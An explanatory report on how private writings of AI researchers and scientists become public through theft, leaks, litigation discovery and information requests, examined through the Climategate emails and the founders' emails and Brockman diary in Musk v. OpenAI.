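# Exposure of AI safety researchers' private communications through leaks and litigation

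## What is exposed, by which routes, and the legal terms involved

In November 2009 an intruder copied more than a thousand climate scientists' emails from a server at the University of East Anglia and posted them online. In May 2026 lawyers for Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, showed a federal jury in California pages from the private diary of its president, Greg Brockman. The headline of Atkins (2026), *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'*, quotes one of the entries. Although the intruder was committing a crime and the lawyers were doing their job, in both cases strangers with a reason to think badly of the writers were soon quoting words meant only for the writers themselves or a few colleagues.

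Leaks and lawsuits can expose the private communications of anyone who writes frankly about the risks of artificial intelligence. Founders and staff of AI companies (the developers of the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) are the most obvious targets, but researchers at universities and nonprofits, campaigners, and people who write official risk reports leave similar records. Many of them are safety researchers, meaning people who study or try to reduce the risks of AI, whether or not they work at an AI company. In emails, chats, diaries and forum posts, they discuss how likely a catastrophe is, which colleagues they trust, who should control the technology and how much to tell the public.

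Writing of this kind can easily be used against its author. A message to a colleague leaves out what they both already know, and it may be a joke or an idea the writer drops by the afternoon. A *hostile reading* quotes a private or informal text, usually without the surrounding exchange, to give it the worst meaning its words allow. Sometimes that is the meaning the writer intended, and people have used private papers to uncover real misconduct as well as to invent it. Whether a reading is fair depends a good deal on how much else the reader can see, which depends on how the text got out.

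### Five routes

An outsider may steal the text, or an insider, someone with legitimate access to it, may leak it to a journalist or post it. The law may also require its holder to hand it over. During *discovery*, a stage of a US lawsuit, each side must give the other relevant documents, including private messages. A *subpoena* is a legal order to produce documents or testify, and it can reach people who are not parties to the case. An official investigation can also compel disclosure. If a public body holds the text, anyone may ask for it with a *freedom-of-information request*, a legal demand for such a body's records. Sometimes the text was already a public post, and an unfriendly reader has just found it.

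| Route | Who chooses what comes out | Does the full record follow? | Can the writer reply before publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by an outsider | The thief, then whoever quotes from the haul | Rarely; even a large haul may be a selection | No |
| Leak by an insider | The leaker, then usually a journalist | Rarely; the employer holds the rest and seldom wants to publish it | Only if a journalist asks for comment |
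| Compelled disclosure | The side or agency that demanded the documents, out of what the holder produced | In part; both sides can file more, but much stays confidential | Often, through lawyers, if the writer is a party; less often if not |
| Freedom-of-information request | The requester sets the terms, and the public body removes what the law exempts | Only what the body holds and the request covers | Sometimes, if the body consults the writer before release |
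| Rediscovery of a public post | Whoever finds it | Yes, while the page or an archived copy survives | No, though the writer can answer publicly afterwards |

A large set of stolen documents can still be incomplete. The East Anglia archive spanned thirteen years of correspondence, but the thief seems to have filtered it beforehand, and the public quarrel was over a handful of messages. Readers also have no way to ask a thief for the rest. An insider who leaks usually knows the context, which helps the reader, but may share only the part that supports a grievance or a warning. The employer could correct a misleading extract by publishing the whole thread, but this would expose more of its own staff, so a company that complains about missing context often has that context and withholds it.

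When a lawsuit compels disclosure, a judge may limit what becomes public. The writer's side normally knows what it has handed over, and its lawyers can argue over confidentiality before anything is published and show the court the surrounding passages. This protects against selective quotation, but mainly for the parties to the case. A researcher named in someone else's email may have no lawyer involved and may not know that the email is about to become public.

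Official investigators work under different rules. Prosecutors may keep documents confidential until a trial, while a legislative committee may decide to print them in a report. What they find can be important. One example is the case of Sam Bankman-Fried, who was convicted of fraud over the collapse of his cryptocurrency exchange FTX. US prosecutors obtained his top lieutenant's journal and her running list of "Things Sam Is Freaking Out About", as Mint's *The secret diary that Has spilled into the Musk vs. OpenAI feud* recalls. Few people would argue that the prosecutors should have ignored the journal because she wrote it for herself.

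Freedom-of-information law has a narrower reach because it applies only to public bodies. But if an employee of a private AI company emails a professor at a state university or an adviser in a ministry, a requester may be able to get the recipient's copy. The recipient's institution, not the employee, then decides which exemptions to claim.

Old public posts are an exception because a critic can only draw attention to what is already public, so the author cannot say that anyone broke a confidence. The whole discussion, including replies and retractions, is usually one click away. But a reader who sees the quotation in a newspaper or on social media may never read it, and the author may have changed his mind ten years ago in a place that nobody quotes.

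### From a private message to a public exhibit

In a lawsuit, many people can see a document without it becoming public. Suppose an engineer at an AI company messages a colleague that last week's safety test was just for show, and a year later a customer sues the company in a US federal court.

Once the company can reasonably expect a lawsuit or an investigation, it must stop deleting records that may bear on the matter. This duty is called a *legal hold*. The company then has to switch off *disappearing messages*, the chat setting that deletes messages automatically after a set time, wherever the conversations might be relevant. Destroying or failing to keep evidence that one had a duty to preserve is *spoliation*. A judge can penalise it, in serious cases by telling jurors that they may assume the missing record was bad for the side that failed to keep it. If the engineer's message had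 expired on a routine schedule before anyone foresaw a dispute, its loss would normally not count as spoliation.

Another route is the document request. Under *Rule 34* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, one party to a lawsuit may ask another for documents and electronic data in its "possession, custody, or control", including writings, drawings, sound recordings and images. The rule lists no exception for writing meant to be private, so a party can request a diary on a laptop just as it can request the minutes of a board meeting. According to Florida Justice's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 34*, a law firm's summary, the other side has 30 days to respond, must make any objection specific, and must state whether it is withholding anything because of that objection. A court may also compel people outside the lawsuit to produce documents under a separate rule on subpoenas, according to the clause reproduced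 in FindLaw's *eDiscovery Federal Rule 34*.

According to *Confidential Discovery* (Reagan, 2012), a party has a presumptive right to everything in its opponent's control that is material to the case, as long as it knows how to ask. The Federal Judicial Center, the research and education body of the US federal courts, published this pocket guide for judges. The customer's lawyers can therefore request internal messages about safety testing without knowing that the engineer's message exists.

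The company may withhold anything covered by *attorney-client privilege*, the rule that confidential communications made to get or give legal advice need not be disclosed. The engineer's remark to a colleague does not qualify, but a message asking the company's lawyer whether the test met a legal requirement probably would. A company can also lose the privilege by its own conduct. Reagan describes a case from the 1990s in which a defendant waived the privilege by arguing that it had acted on its lawyers' advice, and the courts held that the waiver went further than the defendant wanted.

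A message the company hands over in discovery is not yet public. Parties once filed discovery material with the court, where anyone could ask to see it, but they now keep it themselves, and outsiders have no right to see unfiled material. However, the side that receives the message is presumptively free to show it to others, including journalists. The company will therefore usually seek a *protective order*, a court order limiting who may see documents produced in discovery. Such orders also help the side requesting the documents, because an opponent hands them over more readily when they will not reach the press.

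To get a protective order, the company must show "good cause", meaning that disclosure would cause a clearly defined and serious injury. Embarrassment is one of the harms listed in the rule, but it rarely suffices. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group*, a 1986 decision that Reagan quotes at length, a federal appeals court reasoned that releasing almost anything a person wrote in private will tend to embarrass somebody. An applicant whose main worry is embarrassment must show that it would be particularly serious. A business must go further and show with some specificity that the embarrassment would significantly harm its competitive and financial position. By that standard, the engineer's bluntness is not in itself a reason to grant a protective order.

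In large cases, the judge usually issues a blanket order at the start instead of hearing arguments over each document. Each side then marks its own material as confidential if it believes in good faith that there is good cause. Some items may carry a stricter label that lets the opposing party's lawyers read them but not the party itself. If an opponent challenges a label, the side that applied it has to justify it for that particular document.

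A protective order has other weak points. It cannot stop a party from disclosing information the party learned elsewhere. News organisations can ask to join the case to challenge the order, and courts often let them. In several regions, including the one that covers California, where OpenAI is based, a subpoena from a grand jury (the panel that decides whether to bring criminal charges) automatically overrides a civil protective order.

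People also break or evade these orders, and a leak can be made to look like compelled disclosure. Reagan recounts a case against a drug manufacturer in which an expert witness wanted to spread confidential documents. He encouraged a lawyer to subpoena them in a marginally related lawsuit. The order required him to give the company a chance to object, but he handed the documents over without doing so, and the lawyer passed them to the press. The courts forbade further distribution and ordered the documents returned, but journalists already had them.

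Whether the public can see a discovery document depends mainly on how a party uses it in court. According to *Sealing Court Records and Proceedings* (Reagan, 2010), the companion guide, the public gains a qualified right to see the document once a party files it with a motion that could decide the case. That right is much weaker when the document is filed in a dispute about discovery itself. If the case reaches trial and a lawyer presents the message as evidence, it becomes an *exhibit*, and exhibits usually become public.

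The company can still ask the judge to seal the filing, but the standard for sealing is usually far stricter than the one for a protective order, and judges often ask for compelling reasons, according to a survey of case law on the U.S. Courts website. The judge can also unseal the filing later if the opponent or a newspaper persuades them that the reasons for secrecy were never good enough or no longer hold. The routine redactions in federal filings would not help the engineer much, because they cover details such as account numbers, birth dates and children's names, not unflattering opinions of a safety test.

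Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's diary in discovery and revealed in January 2026 that they had it. The judge quoted it in the ruling that sent the case to trial, and it went before the jury in May. All this happened despite OpenAI's complaint that the extracts were out of context. A judge who admits a document is deciding whether the jury may see it, not whether one side has interpreted it fairly.

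A document kept from the jury can still become public. Mint's *The messy courtroom drama over AI’s biggest breakup* quotes, from legal filings, a message Musk sent Brockman two days before the trial, warning him that he and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would be "the most hated men in America". OpenAI's lawyers had tried to introduce the exchange as evidence. Mediafax's *Președintele OpenAI dezvăluie că participația sa în companie valorează 30 de miliarde*, citing an Associated Press account, reported that the judge refused, but the filing had already made Musk's words public.

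The amount of exposure also does not depend on what decides the case. According to CTech's *Inside the Musk-OpenAI trial*, the lawsuit brought thousands of pages of internal documents to light. Semafor reported that the jury then found Musk had sued too late. If a lawsuit settles early, a far more damaging message may stay in the lawyers' files for good because nobody needed to file it with the court.

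### Candour and evidence

People deciding how to respond to a danger need to be able to state the worst case before they know whether it is realistic, doubt a colleague's plan, and try out positions they may abandon. If they expect an adversary to read every line, some of them will write less, move the discussion to a phone call, or not pursue the question. This is known as the *chilling effect*, in which people say, write or research less because they fear exposure or punishment. It is hard to measure because doing so requires evidence of what people did not write. Brockman testified that he stopped writing about OpenAI in his journal in 2023 but, according to Mint, did not say why.

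Courts, regulators, journalists and the public also need to know what powerful organisations know. Press releases are poor evidence of this because organisations write them for the public. If a company tells its customers that a system is safe while its engineers tell each other that the tests are just for show, the internal messages may be the only proof of the discrepancy. The case for open courts is similar. Reagan lists accountability and public confidence among the reasons for deciding disputes in public.

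US civil procedure handles the conflict largely through timing. A party must disclose the message to its opponent early in the case, under whatever confidentiality the judge allows. The public's claim to see it becomes strong only when someone relies on it in asking the court for a decision. Theft, leaks and the rediscovery of old posts have no intermediate stage in which a judge can limit who sees the message.

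## Climategate: what the emails said, how they were read and what the inquiries found

The Climatic Research Unit (CRU) at the University of East Anglia had only about 16 staff in 2010, but governments had come to rely on two lines of its work. Its scientists compiled one of the main records of land temperature since 1850 and used tree rings to estimate temperatures over the past thousand years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, cited both prominently, and members of the unit helped write the panel's reports. Bloggers who distrusted the results had spent years asking the unit for its data.

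The intruder took the emails and other files from the unit's backup server and uploaded them to the server of a blog run by climate scientists, where the breach came to light on 17 November 2009. Two days later an anonymous comment on a sceptical blog linked to the files and called them "a random selection of correspondence, code, and documents". Other blogs soon posted extracts, and the press took up the story on 20 November, shortly before the Copenhagen climate summit opened on 7 December. Norfolk Police closed their investigation in July 2012 without identifying a culprit. They believed the attacker had worked remotely over the internet, and they found no evidence that anyone at the university had taken part.

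The university commissioned a review under Sir Muir Russell, who headed Scotland's Judicial Appointments Board. In *The Independent Climate Change E-mails Review*, Russell, Boulton and colleagues (2010) counted 1,073 emails by 166 authors, written between March 1996 and November 2009. The printed emails, including many duplicates, ran to 3,375 pages. Seven people wrote about 62% of the emails. Most readers saw only a few sentences, two of which became famous.

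### "Hide the decline"

On 16 November 1999 Phil Jones, who was the unit's director when the emails came out, wrote to the colleagues whose data he was using for a graph. He told them he had "just completed Mike's Nature trick of adding in the real temps" to every curve from 1981 onwards, and "from 1961 for Keith's to hide the decline".

"Mike" was Michael Mann, an American climatologist who had published a temperature reconstruction in the journal *Nature* the year before. "Keith" was Keith Briffa, the unit's tree-ring specialist. The "real temps" were thermometer readings. Understanding "the decline" requires knowing how scientists estimate past temperatures from tree rings.

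Thermometer records are extensive enough to estimate global temperature only from about 1850. For earlier centuries, scientists use *proxies*, things that responded to temperature and left a trace, such as corals, ice cores and trees. With trees, they measure the width of each annual ring or the density of its wood. They then fit a statistical relation between ring measurements and temperature over the years for which they have both. In the simplest case this is a straight line, T = a + bR, where T is temperature and R is the ring measurement. Applying the same a and b to a ring from 1400 gives an estimate of the temperature that year. The method relies on trees having responded to temperature in the same way throughout.

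Briffa's tree-ring series estimated past temperatures from the density of the wood that trees form late in the growing season. After about 1960 its estimates fall while thermometers show warming, a mismatch researchers call the *divergence problem*. Specialists already knew about it. Within days of the leak, RealClimate (2009), the blog whose server the intruder had used, pointed out that Briffa and colleagues had described the problem in *Nature* in 1998 and had advised against using the part of their series after 1960. Nobody had fully explained it by 2010, according to Russell and colleagues, and it does not affect every tree series.

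"The decline" was a fall in one set of tree-ring estimates, but many commentators, including US Senator Jim Inhofe and Sarah Palin, a former governor of Alaska, took it for a fall in global temperature. Jones was adding thermometer readings to the graph, so any decline in those readings would have been visible. He also used the phrase only for Briffa's series. In the next lines of the email, which few people quoted, he explained that he had joined annual land and sea thermometer averages to Mann's curve, and April-to-September land averages from north of 20°N to the other two (News 9, 2009).

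A better criticism came from Stephen McIntyre, a Canadian who ran the blog Climate Audit and had been challenging Mann's work since 2003. He objected to the graph itself, which appeared on the cover of the World Meteorological Organization's statement on the climate of 1999. It had three curves of smoothed temperature over the past thousand years, each attributed to a published paper. The green curve looked like one continuous line but, as the University of East Anglia's *CRU update 1* (2009) explained, it consisted of proxy data up to 1960 and thermometer data from 1961. According to Climate Audit's *Replicating the “Trick” Diagram* (2009), the join made the tree-ring reconstruction "seem able to model recent temperatures, when it didn't".

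If some trees missed the warming of the late twentieth century, they might also have missed warmth in the Middle Ages. A reader who wants to know whether recent temperatures are unusual should be told about this mismatch, but the statement's cover gave no hint of it. RealClimate answered that Jones had "hidden" the decline in plain sight. That is right for specialists, who could look it up, but the statement was not written mainly for them.

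Jones's first explanation, on 24 November 2009, was that he had shown Briffa's series only up to 1960. Climate Audit's *A good way to deal with a problem* (2009) responded with a copy of the graph, adding a yellow line at 1960 to show that the curve labelled with Briffa's name continues past that year. The tree-ring data did stop at 1960, as Jones said, but McIntyre was right that the curve continued, and that discrepancy is the whole objection to the graph.

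Russell and colleagues took a middle position. They saw nothing wrong with cutting a reconstruction short or splicing two kinds of data, as long as the graph, caption or text made this clear. The caption mentioned both proxies and instrumental records but did not say that one series ended in 1960 or where the data were joined. They therefore called the graph "misleading", especially because a similar figure later appeared in the IPCC's 2001 report and became iconic.

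The review panel would not go as far on intent as McIntyre, who had told them that the trick was "merely the deletion of inconvenient data after 1960". Jones told them that he had written in haste to people who knew the data, and that "trick" meant the best way of dealing with something. The panel accepted that scientists use the word this way and that only the writer can know what he meant. Explanations did not sway readers who had already made up their minds. For example, an update to Climate Audit's *Mike’s Nature trick* (2009) labelled Jones's statement of 24 November a "confession".

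McIntyre also made an argument that did not depend on the meaning of a single word. Climate Audit's *IPCC and the “Trick”* (2009) placed the email alongside others from 1999, when scientists were drafting the IPCC's 2001 report. In one of them, Briffa mentioned "pressure" to present a "nice tidy story" about unprecedented warming. According to the post, he then hurriedly recalculated his series, and the new version had the steep decline that the draft report and the cover graph left out. McIntyre corrected part of this chronology after readers objected, and Briffa's complaint about pressure does not clearly show that he gave in to it. Still, the argument draws on a sequence of messages, and it deserved a fuller answer than it got. Russell and colleagues concentrated on the IPCC's 2007 report because it was the most recent, and that report discusses divergence openly.

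### The "travesty"

The other famous sentence was by Kevin Trenberth of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, who told colleagues that they could not "account for the lack of warming at the moment" and called this "a travesty". According to Cook (2009), who runs a website that rebuts climate sceptics, this was the second most cited email of the affair, and sceptics mostly took it as a private admission that global warming had stopped.

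Trenberth was telling colleagues about a paper he had just published, *An imperative for climate change planning* (Trenberth, 2009). It starts from the fact that 2008 was the coolest year since about 2000, although greenhouse gases were still trapping heat. The usual explanation is natural variability, in particular La Niña, a periodic cooling of the tropical Pacific. Trenberth thought this was incomplete, because heat that does not warm the air must go into the ocean, into melting ice or back out to space, and scientists should be able to say which.

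He tried to account for the extra heat due to human influence from 2004 to mid-2008. He estimated it at about 0.9 watts per square metre, or 145 units a year, where one unit is 10²⁰ joules. Between 20 and 95 units had gone into the ocean. A slightly dimmer sun offset 16, and warming land and melting ice took up about 6. The measurements could not account for the remaining 30 to 100 units, roughly a fifth to two-thirds of the total. For 1993 to 2003, they had accounted for more or less all of the heat.

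The "lack of warming" therefore referred to a few cool years, and "travesty" described the state of the monitoring system. He had made much the same point publicly in a paper that had been online since August, so anyone who wondered whether he privately doubted global warming could have checked it. In the paper, he asks whether scientists have an adequate system for tracking the heat and answers, "no, we do not. But we should!" He also writes that global warming is unequivocally happening.

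UCAR, the consortium that manages Trenberth's research centre, dates his reply (Trenberth, 2009) to December 2009 on its *On the Record* page. By then, a Google search found the quotation in more than 107,000 items. Trenberth wrote in a later paper that the great majority of the web stories and blogs had taken the quotation as a denial of warming. Such a count includes copies, and rebuttals that repeat the sentence, so it is a poor measure of how many people believed the misreading.

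A critic could fairly have cited the email as good evidence that climate scientists in 2009 could not close the planet's energy budget over a period of a few years, and that a leading expert found this exasperating. That would have been an argument for better instruments, but it would have added little, because Trenberth had already published the same point.

### How the hostile reading came about

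The two sentences went through much the same process, which began with selection. The thief took 1,073 emails from a far larger archive, and bloggers and journalists then picked out a handful. Russell and colleagues presumed that the emails had been chosen to support a particular viewpoint, but did not think that the thief had used a simple word search. "Trick", or a longer word containing it, occurs in 65 of the emails and "hide" or "hid" in 48, compared with 453 for "temperature" and 376 for "review".

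A selection of this kind can succeed even if very few messages read badly. Suppose that 1 message in 500 reads badly on its own, whoever wrote it, and that the messages are independent of one another. The probability that at least one of the 1,073 reads badly is then 1 − (499/500)¹⁰⁷³, or about 88%, and the expected number is about two. The rate of 1 in 500 is made up. At 1 in 2,000, the probability would be about 42%.

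The thief could search the whole archive. The review estimated that the released emails were less than 0.3% of those that the key people had stored. If that is right, the archive held more than 350,000. Even if only 1 message in 10,000 reads badly, we would expect about 36 such messages. Honest and dishonest scientists alike would have written some, so finding one is almost no evidence of whether the writer was honest. A message is stronger evidence if it reports an act that somebody can check, or if it belongs to a pattern.

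The readers and the investigators also lacked the rest of the correspondence, so nobody could say how typical the released messages were. The police held the backup server as evidence. After long negotiations, an independent analyst got access to the mailboxes on secure premises, but the review abandoned the effort because it judged the work too slow and expensive for what it was likely to yield.

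The stolen files themselves contained some of the missing context. In February 2006, while helping to write the IPCC's next report, Briffa warned a co-author not to claim more than they could justify: "Let us not try to over egg the pudding." Three years earlier he had told colleagues that he was not among those with an unshakable belief in Mann's result. Such messages, which were as easy to find as "hide the decline" but did not go viral, count against the theory that the group had agreed on a conclusion in advance.

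Some words, most obviously "trick", took on a different meaning when they reached a wider audience. Briffa also used "bodge", British slang for a clumsy repair, for an adjustment he had made in 1992, when he raised part of a wood-density series to agree with the ring widths from the same trees. He had described the procedure in full in the paper, and later work traced the mismatch to the statistical technique of the time, but out of context the word sounds like a confession of sloppy work. An honest critic had to address the published method, which had been in a journal for 17 years. Russell and colleagues thought it unreasonable that people were still using the word against him.

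The timing also added to the emails' impact. The quoted sentences, including the one from the ten-year-old "trick" email, reached the public less than three weeks before the Copenhagen climate summit, where, according to the review, participants referred to them extensively. RealClimate suspected that the timing was deliberate, which is plausible but unproven, since nobody has identified the thief.

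The first replies came from the accused. RealClimate and the university both explained the "trick" within days, and the university called it "ludicrous" to suppose that the word referred to anything untoward. That was a defensible reading of the word, but it didn't address whether the graph had misled anyone, and on that the critics turned out to be right. Inquiries by people with less of a stake took longer. According to the Independent Climate Change Email Review (2010), the university announced the Russell review on 3 December, four days before the summit. A House of Commons committee reported on 31 March 2010, a panel on the unit's science on 14 April, and Russell on 7 July, more than seven months after the story broke. Satter (2010) reported that day, in *'Climategate' inquiry mostly vindicates scientists*, that many in the field hoped Russell's findings would calm the uproar.

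### Data requests and deleted emails

On one subject, the emails record things people did, not just remarks that were misunderstood, and those actions look worse the more of the emails one reads.

The UK's Freedom of Information Act, which applies to universities, took effect in January 2005, alongside separate regulations for environmental information. In emails from that time, Jones treated the law as a nuisance to keep quiet about. On 2 February 2005 he told Mann that if two of their critics ever heard of the Act, "I think I'll delete the file rather than send to anyone". Later that month he asked three colleagues not to "tell anybody that the UK has a Freedom of Information Act". Either remark, taken alone, might have been a joke.

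In 2007 a requester asked the University of East Anglia for a list of the weather stations behind the Climatic Research Unit's temperature record. It was the first request the university formally logged for the unit. The university replied that the raw data were available on other websites. The requester wrote back that without the list he could not tell which of the thousands of stations to look up. On appeal the university promised him the station identifiers, and he received them about six months later, after another reminder.

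The log shows only four information requests in 2007, two in 2008 and one in the first half of 2009. Then about 60 arrived in the five days from 24 July. Most asked for confidentiality agreements covering data from particular countries, and one sender forgot to replace the template's instruction to insert "5 or so countries" that nobody had asked about yet. So the scientists were right that they faced an organised campaign. Russell and colleagues agreed that such campaigns could overwhelm a small unit, but thought CRU had helped cause this one by being so unhelpful with the first few requests.

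In the most serious message, sent on 29 May 2008, Jones asked Mann, "Can you delete any emails you may have had with Keith re AR4?" Keith was Briffa, and AR4 was the IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report, published the year before. Jones said he wanted two other researchers to do the same and that Briffa would too. On 3 December he told another colleague that he had "deleted loads of emails" about two months earlier. A week later he mentioned that the university's information officer had told him not to delete emails, except to keep his mailbox manageable.

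It is hard to think of any missing context that would make the request of 29 May innocent. That same month David Holland, an electrical engineer, had asked the university for all of Briffa's emails about the report. Given Holland's request, Russell and colleagues reached a surprisingly mild conclusion. They found "clear incitement to delete" but said they had seen no evidence of an attempt to delete information that somebody had already requested.

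The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator for such requests, was more critical. Intentionally destroying requested information is an offence under the Act, and in its July 2010 decision the Office described the emails as prima facie evidence of an offence, meaning evidence strong enough on its face to call for an answer. It could not investigate because any prosecution had to begin within six months of the act, and the emails came to light about a year after that deadline. It also found that the university had failed to answer Holland within the legal time limit. Holland was content to let his complaint drop. No court tested the evidence, and the Commons committee had warned in March that it would be premature to say the university had broken the law without a full investigation.

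The press misreported this finding too. In January 2010 a deputy commissioner told a journalist that the university had mishandled Holland's requests for emails, but *The Times* reported that the university had broken the law by refusing to hand over its raw data. The committee criticised the regulator for telling the press more than it could substantiate, and the regulator declined to correct the newspaper.

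The requesters eventually won access to the data. In June 2011 the Information Commissioner ordered the university to release station data that it had already shared with an American researcher, although some national weather services had not agreed to the release and one had refused. A few months later the Commissioner's office issued guidance for universities, which recognised that researchers need some room to exchange views privately. Holland had requested conversations, while most of the others had requested data, but the two kinds of request had been treated as one issue from the start.

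Many of the emails that Jones deleted probably survived on a backup server, according to the review, and became public through the theft. The university's central administrators had not realised that the server kept copies for long periods. The case shows that a deletion can fail and leave behind a message about deleting.

### The inquiries and their critics

The Russell review is the fullest of the official reports. It sensibly treated the emails as pointers to other evidence, on the grounds that an email is rarely definitive proof of what happened. Its main conclusion was that the scientists' "rigour and honesty as scientists are not in doubt". It also found "a consistent pattern of failing to display the proper degree of openness" and blamed the university as well as the unit.

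The Muir Russell review did its best work without using the emails. Some critics had claimed that CRU withheld or adjusted temperature data to manufacture warming. The review team downloaded station data from public sources and calculated the trend itself. The result was much the same for every reasonable selection of stations it tried, with adjusted or unadjusted data. The review later published its code, so anyone who doubts the result can repeat the calculation, which they could not do with a judgement about someone's sincerity.

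The team also looked at three cases in which the scientists had allegedly pressed journals to suppress hostile papers. It found strong language but no subversion of peer review. Members of the unit called critics or their work "prat", "dishonest" and "crap". Russell and colleagues attributed most of this to people being less inhibited in email than in letters. But they suspected that the scientists' solidarity against attack may have kept some of them from recognising valid criticism.

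One exchange remained troubling even in context. While working on the 2007 IPCC report, Briffa privately sent reviewers' comments to Eugene Wahl, an outside researcher, and asked him to keep them to himself. The message looks like collusion because Wahl had written a paper defending Mann's reconstruction. But Briffa also wrote in it that he feared he was not being as objective as he should be, and he asked whether the draft was fair to the sceptics. The review concluded that he had been trying to settle a scientific question, though it acknowledged that his insistence on confidentiality implied he knew the conduct was questionable.

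Four reviews before Russell's had also found neither scientific misconduct nor manipulation of peer review, according to the blog Scholars and Rogues (2010): two by Pennsylvania State University, which employed Mann, one by the Commons committee, and one by a panel under Lord Oxburgh, which the University of East Anglia had asked to assess the unit's science. One of the four had said that the scientists should have been more open. Newspapers shortened these findings. The headline of Vergano's *Probe clears scientists in 'Climategate'* gives only the acquittal, though the article also mentions the call for more openness.

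The most sustained attack on the British inquiries came from Andrew Montford, a blogger who had written a book against Mann's reconstruction. The foreword to his report, *Climategate Inquiries*, lists the main complaints: the inquiries were hurried, their terms of reference were unclear, and too little care went into making the panels balanced and independent or keeping the process independent of the people under investigation. Its strongest example is that the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, let CRU suggest papers for the Oxburgh panel to examine.

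The Russell team had dealt with some of this in advance. A page of the Independent Climate Change Email Review states that none of its members had links to CRU or the IPCC. Its report says the team published nearly all the submissions it received and notes of most of its interviews. The team interviewed the unit's staff but not the critics because it was going to make findings about the staff, which gave them a right to be heard. It saw no need for public hearings because its conclusions rested on facts that others could check.

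These answers are only partial. The university under investigation appointed the chairman and set his target date, and the statement about links does not cover links to the university. A team that interviews one side and relies on written submissions from the other will also tend to miss follow-up questions that the second side would have asked. The review gave up on the archive partly for lack of time, which is roughly what Montford meant by "hurried".

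Possible bias in the inquiries matters more for some findings than for others. It matters a good deal for the Oxburgh panel, because if the people under investigation help to choose the papers, a favourable verdict on those papers is weak evidence about the rest. Russell's report cannot fill that gap, since he expressly offered no opinion on the validity of the science. Bias matters much less for the temperature record, which anyone can recalculate. A panel bent on whitewashing the unit would also hardly have called its most famous graph misleading or written of incitement to delete emails. Any bias would probably be in the judgements about motive and the lenient reading of the deletion request.

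### The effect on public opinion

Russell and colleagues state that the release reduced global confidence in climate science, but they cite no survey. *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2013) is the best-known attempt to measure this effect. It compares nationally representative surveys of American adults from autumn 2008 (2,164 respondents) and the turn of 2009 to 2010 (1,001 respondents). The share who thought that global warming was happening fell from 71% to 57%. With samples of that size, chance alone would rarely produce a change of more than about four points.

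The surveys show that opinion changed, but they don't establish that the emails caused the change. Between the surveys, the United States also had a severe recession, a new president, some cold weather and less news coverage of the climate. The Pew Research Center's polls, with a differently worded question, had already shown a fall from 71% to 57% between April 2008 and October 2009, before the emails became public. Leiserowitz and colleagues discuss these rival explanations and still conclude that the affair had a significant effect on belief and on trust in scientists. They rely partly on what respondents who had heard of the affair said about its effect on their views. People are not very good at judging what has influenced their views, and someone who already doubted the science may well name the scandal as a reason.

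They found that the loss of trust occurred mainly among political conservatives and people with strongly individualistic values, and that Americans as a whole still trusted scientists on global warming more than any other source. This pattern fits the idea that the emails gave people who were already inclined to doubt a reason to do so openly. In a 2012 article on the affair's legacy, Maibach and colleagues likewise judged that it had deepened an existing decline in public engagement.

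*Public interest in climate change over the past decade* (Anderegg and Goldsmith, 2014) used web search volume to examine how long the effect lasted, which two surveys cannot show. Interest in global warming had been falling since a peak in 2007. Searches for sceptical terms rose sharply around the email release, and again around the discovery of an error about Himalayan glaciers in an IPCC report, but Anderegg and Goldsmith found no effect lasting more than a few months in either case.

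This is only partly reassuring, because search data measure curiosity, and someone who decided in December 2009 that climate science was a fraud had no reason to keep looking it up. The data also don't show who was searching or whether they believed what they found. None of the three studies had a comparison group that had never heard of the emails. The emails seem most likely to have had a modest and mostly short-lived effect on the public at large, and a larger one on people who were already suspicious. But the evidence is also consistent with a lasting loss of trust among people who were already suspicious.

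## Founders' emails and a private diary in Musk v. OpenAI

In Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which the court lists as *Musk v. Altman*, lawyers on both sides had the documents, so when one side published an extract, the other could often publish the lines around it. The people who investigated Climategate, by contrast, never got to read the archive the stolen emails came from.

Musk, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who became OpenAI's chief scientist, founded the organisation as a nonprofit in December 2015. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, for the benefit of the public. Musk gave about $38 million. He left the board in February 2018, and a year later OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary, which Microsoft went on to fund. In August 2024 Musk sued in federal court. He claimed he had donated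 on the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and be open source, meaning that it would publish its technology for others to use. He alleged that this created a charitable trust, that OpenAI broke it with Microsoft's knowing help, and that Altman and Brockman lied to him about their plans. OpenAI's lawyers argued that the donations were unconditional, according to The Decoder (2026). The company also accused Musk of trying to slow a competitor of his own AI company, xAI.

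### How the documents came out

OpenAI published the first emails voluntarily. On 5 March 2024, in response to an earlier version of the lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) posted a defence signed by Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and two colleagues, and attached a few emails from 2015 to 2018. After Musk moved to federal court that August, filings in the case made many more of the founders' emails public. In December OpenAI responded by publishing a second collection of emails and its own timeline.

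Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers considered some of these emails when Musk asked her to stop OpenAI's restructuring until trial. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that she called them "highly suggestive" in her 2025 ruling but did not think they justified an injunction. She called whether a charitable trust existed "a toss-up". She also saw evidence that Musk had himself considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company.

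In October 2025 lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath in a pretrial deposition. The transcript became public within weeks and dealt largely with November 2023, when OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive and he returned five days later.

On 17 October 2025 OpenAI (2025) filed a motion for summary judgment, asking the court to decide the case without a trial because no important fact was in dispute. The public has a stronger claim to see documents filed with such a motion, so OpenAI's attempt to end the case early helped to make the evidence public. Musk's lawyers opposed the motion with exhibits that included Brockman's journal. The hearing took place on 7 January 2026. According to *Judge Clears Musk's OpenAI Lawsuit for March Jury Trial*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle, the records newly unsealed at that stage included emails, texts and an entry from the journal.

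Gonzalez Rogers ruled on 15 January, and FindLaw has the text under the title *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. She quoted the journal at length but granted the parties' request to keep other material sealed, because much of it was irrelevant to the motions. She would reconsider the sealing of any documents they used as trial exhibits.

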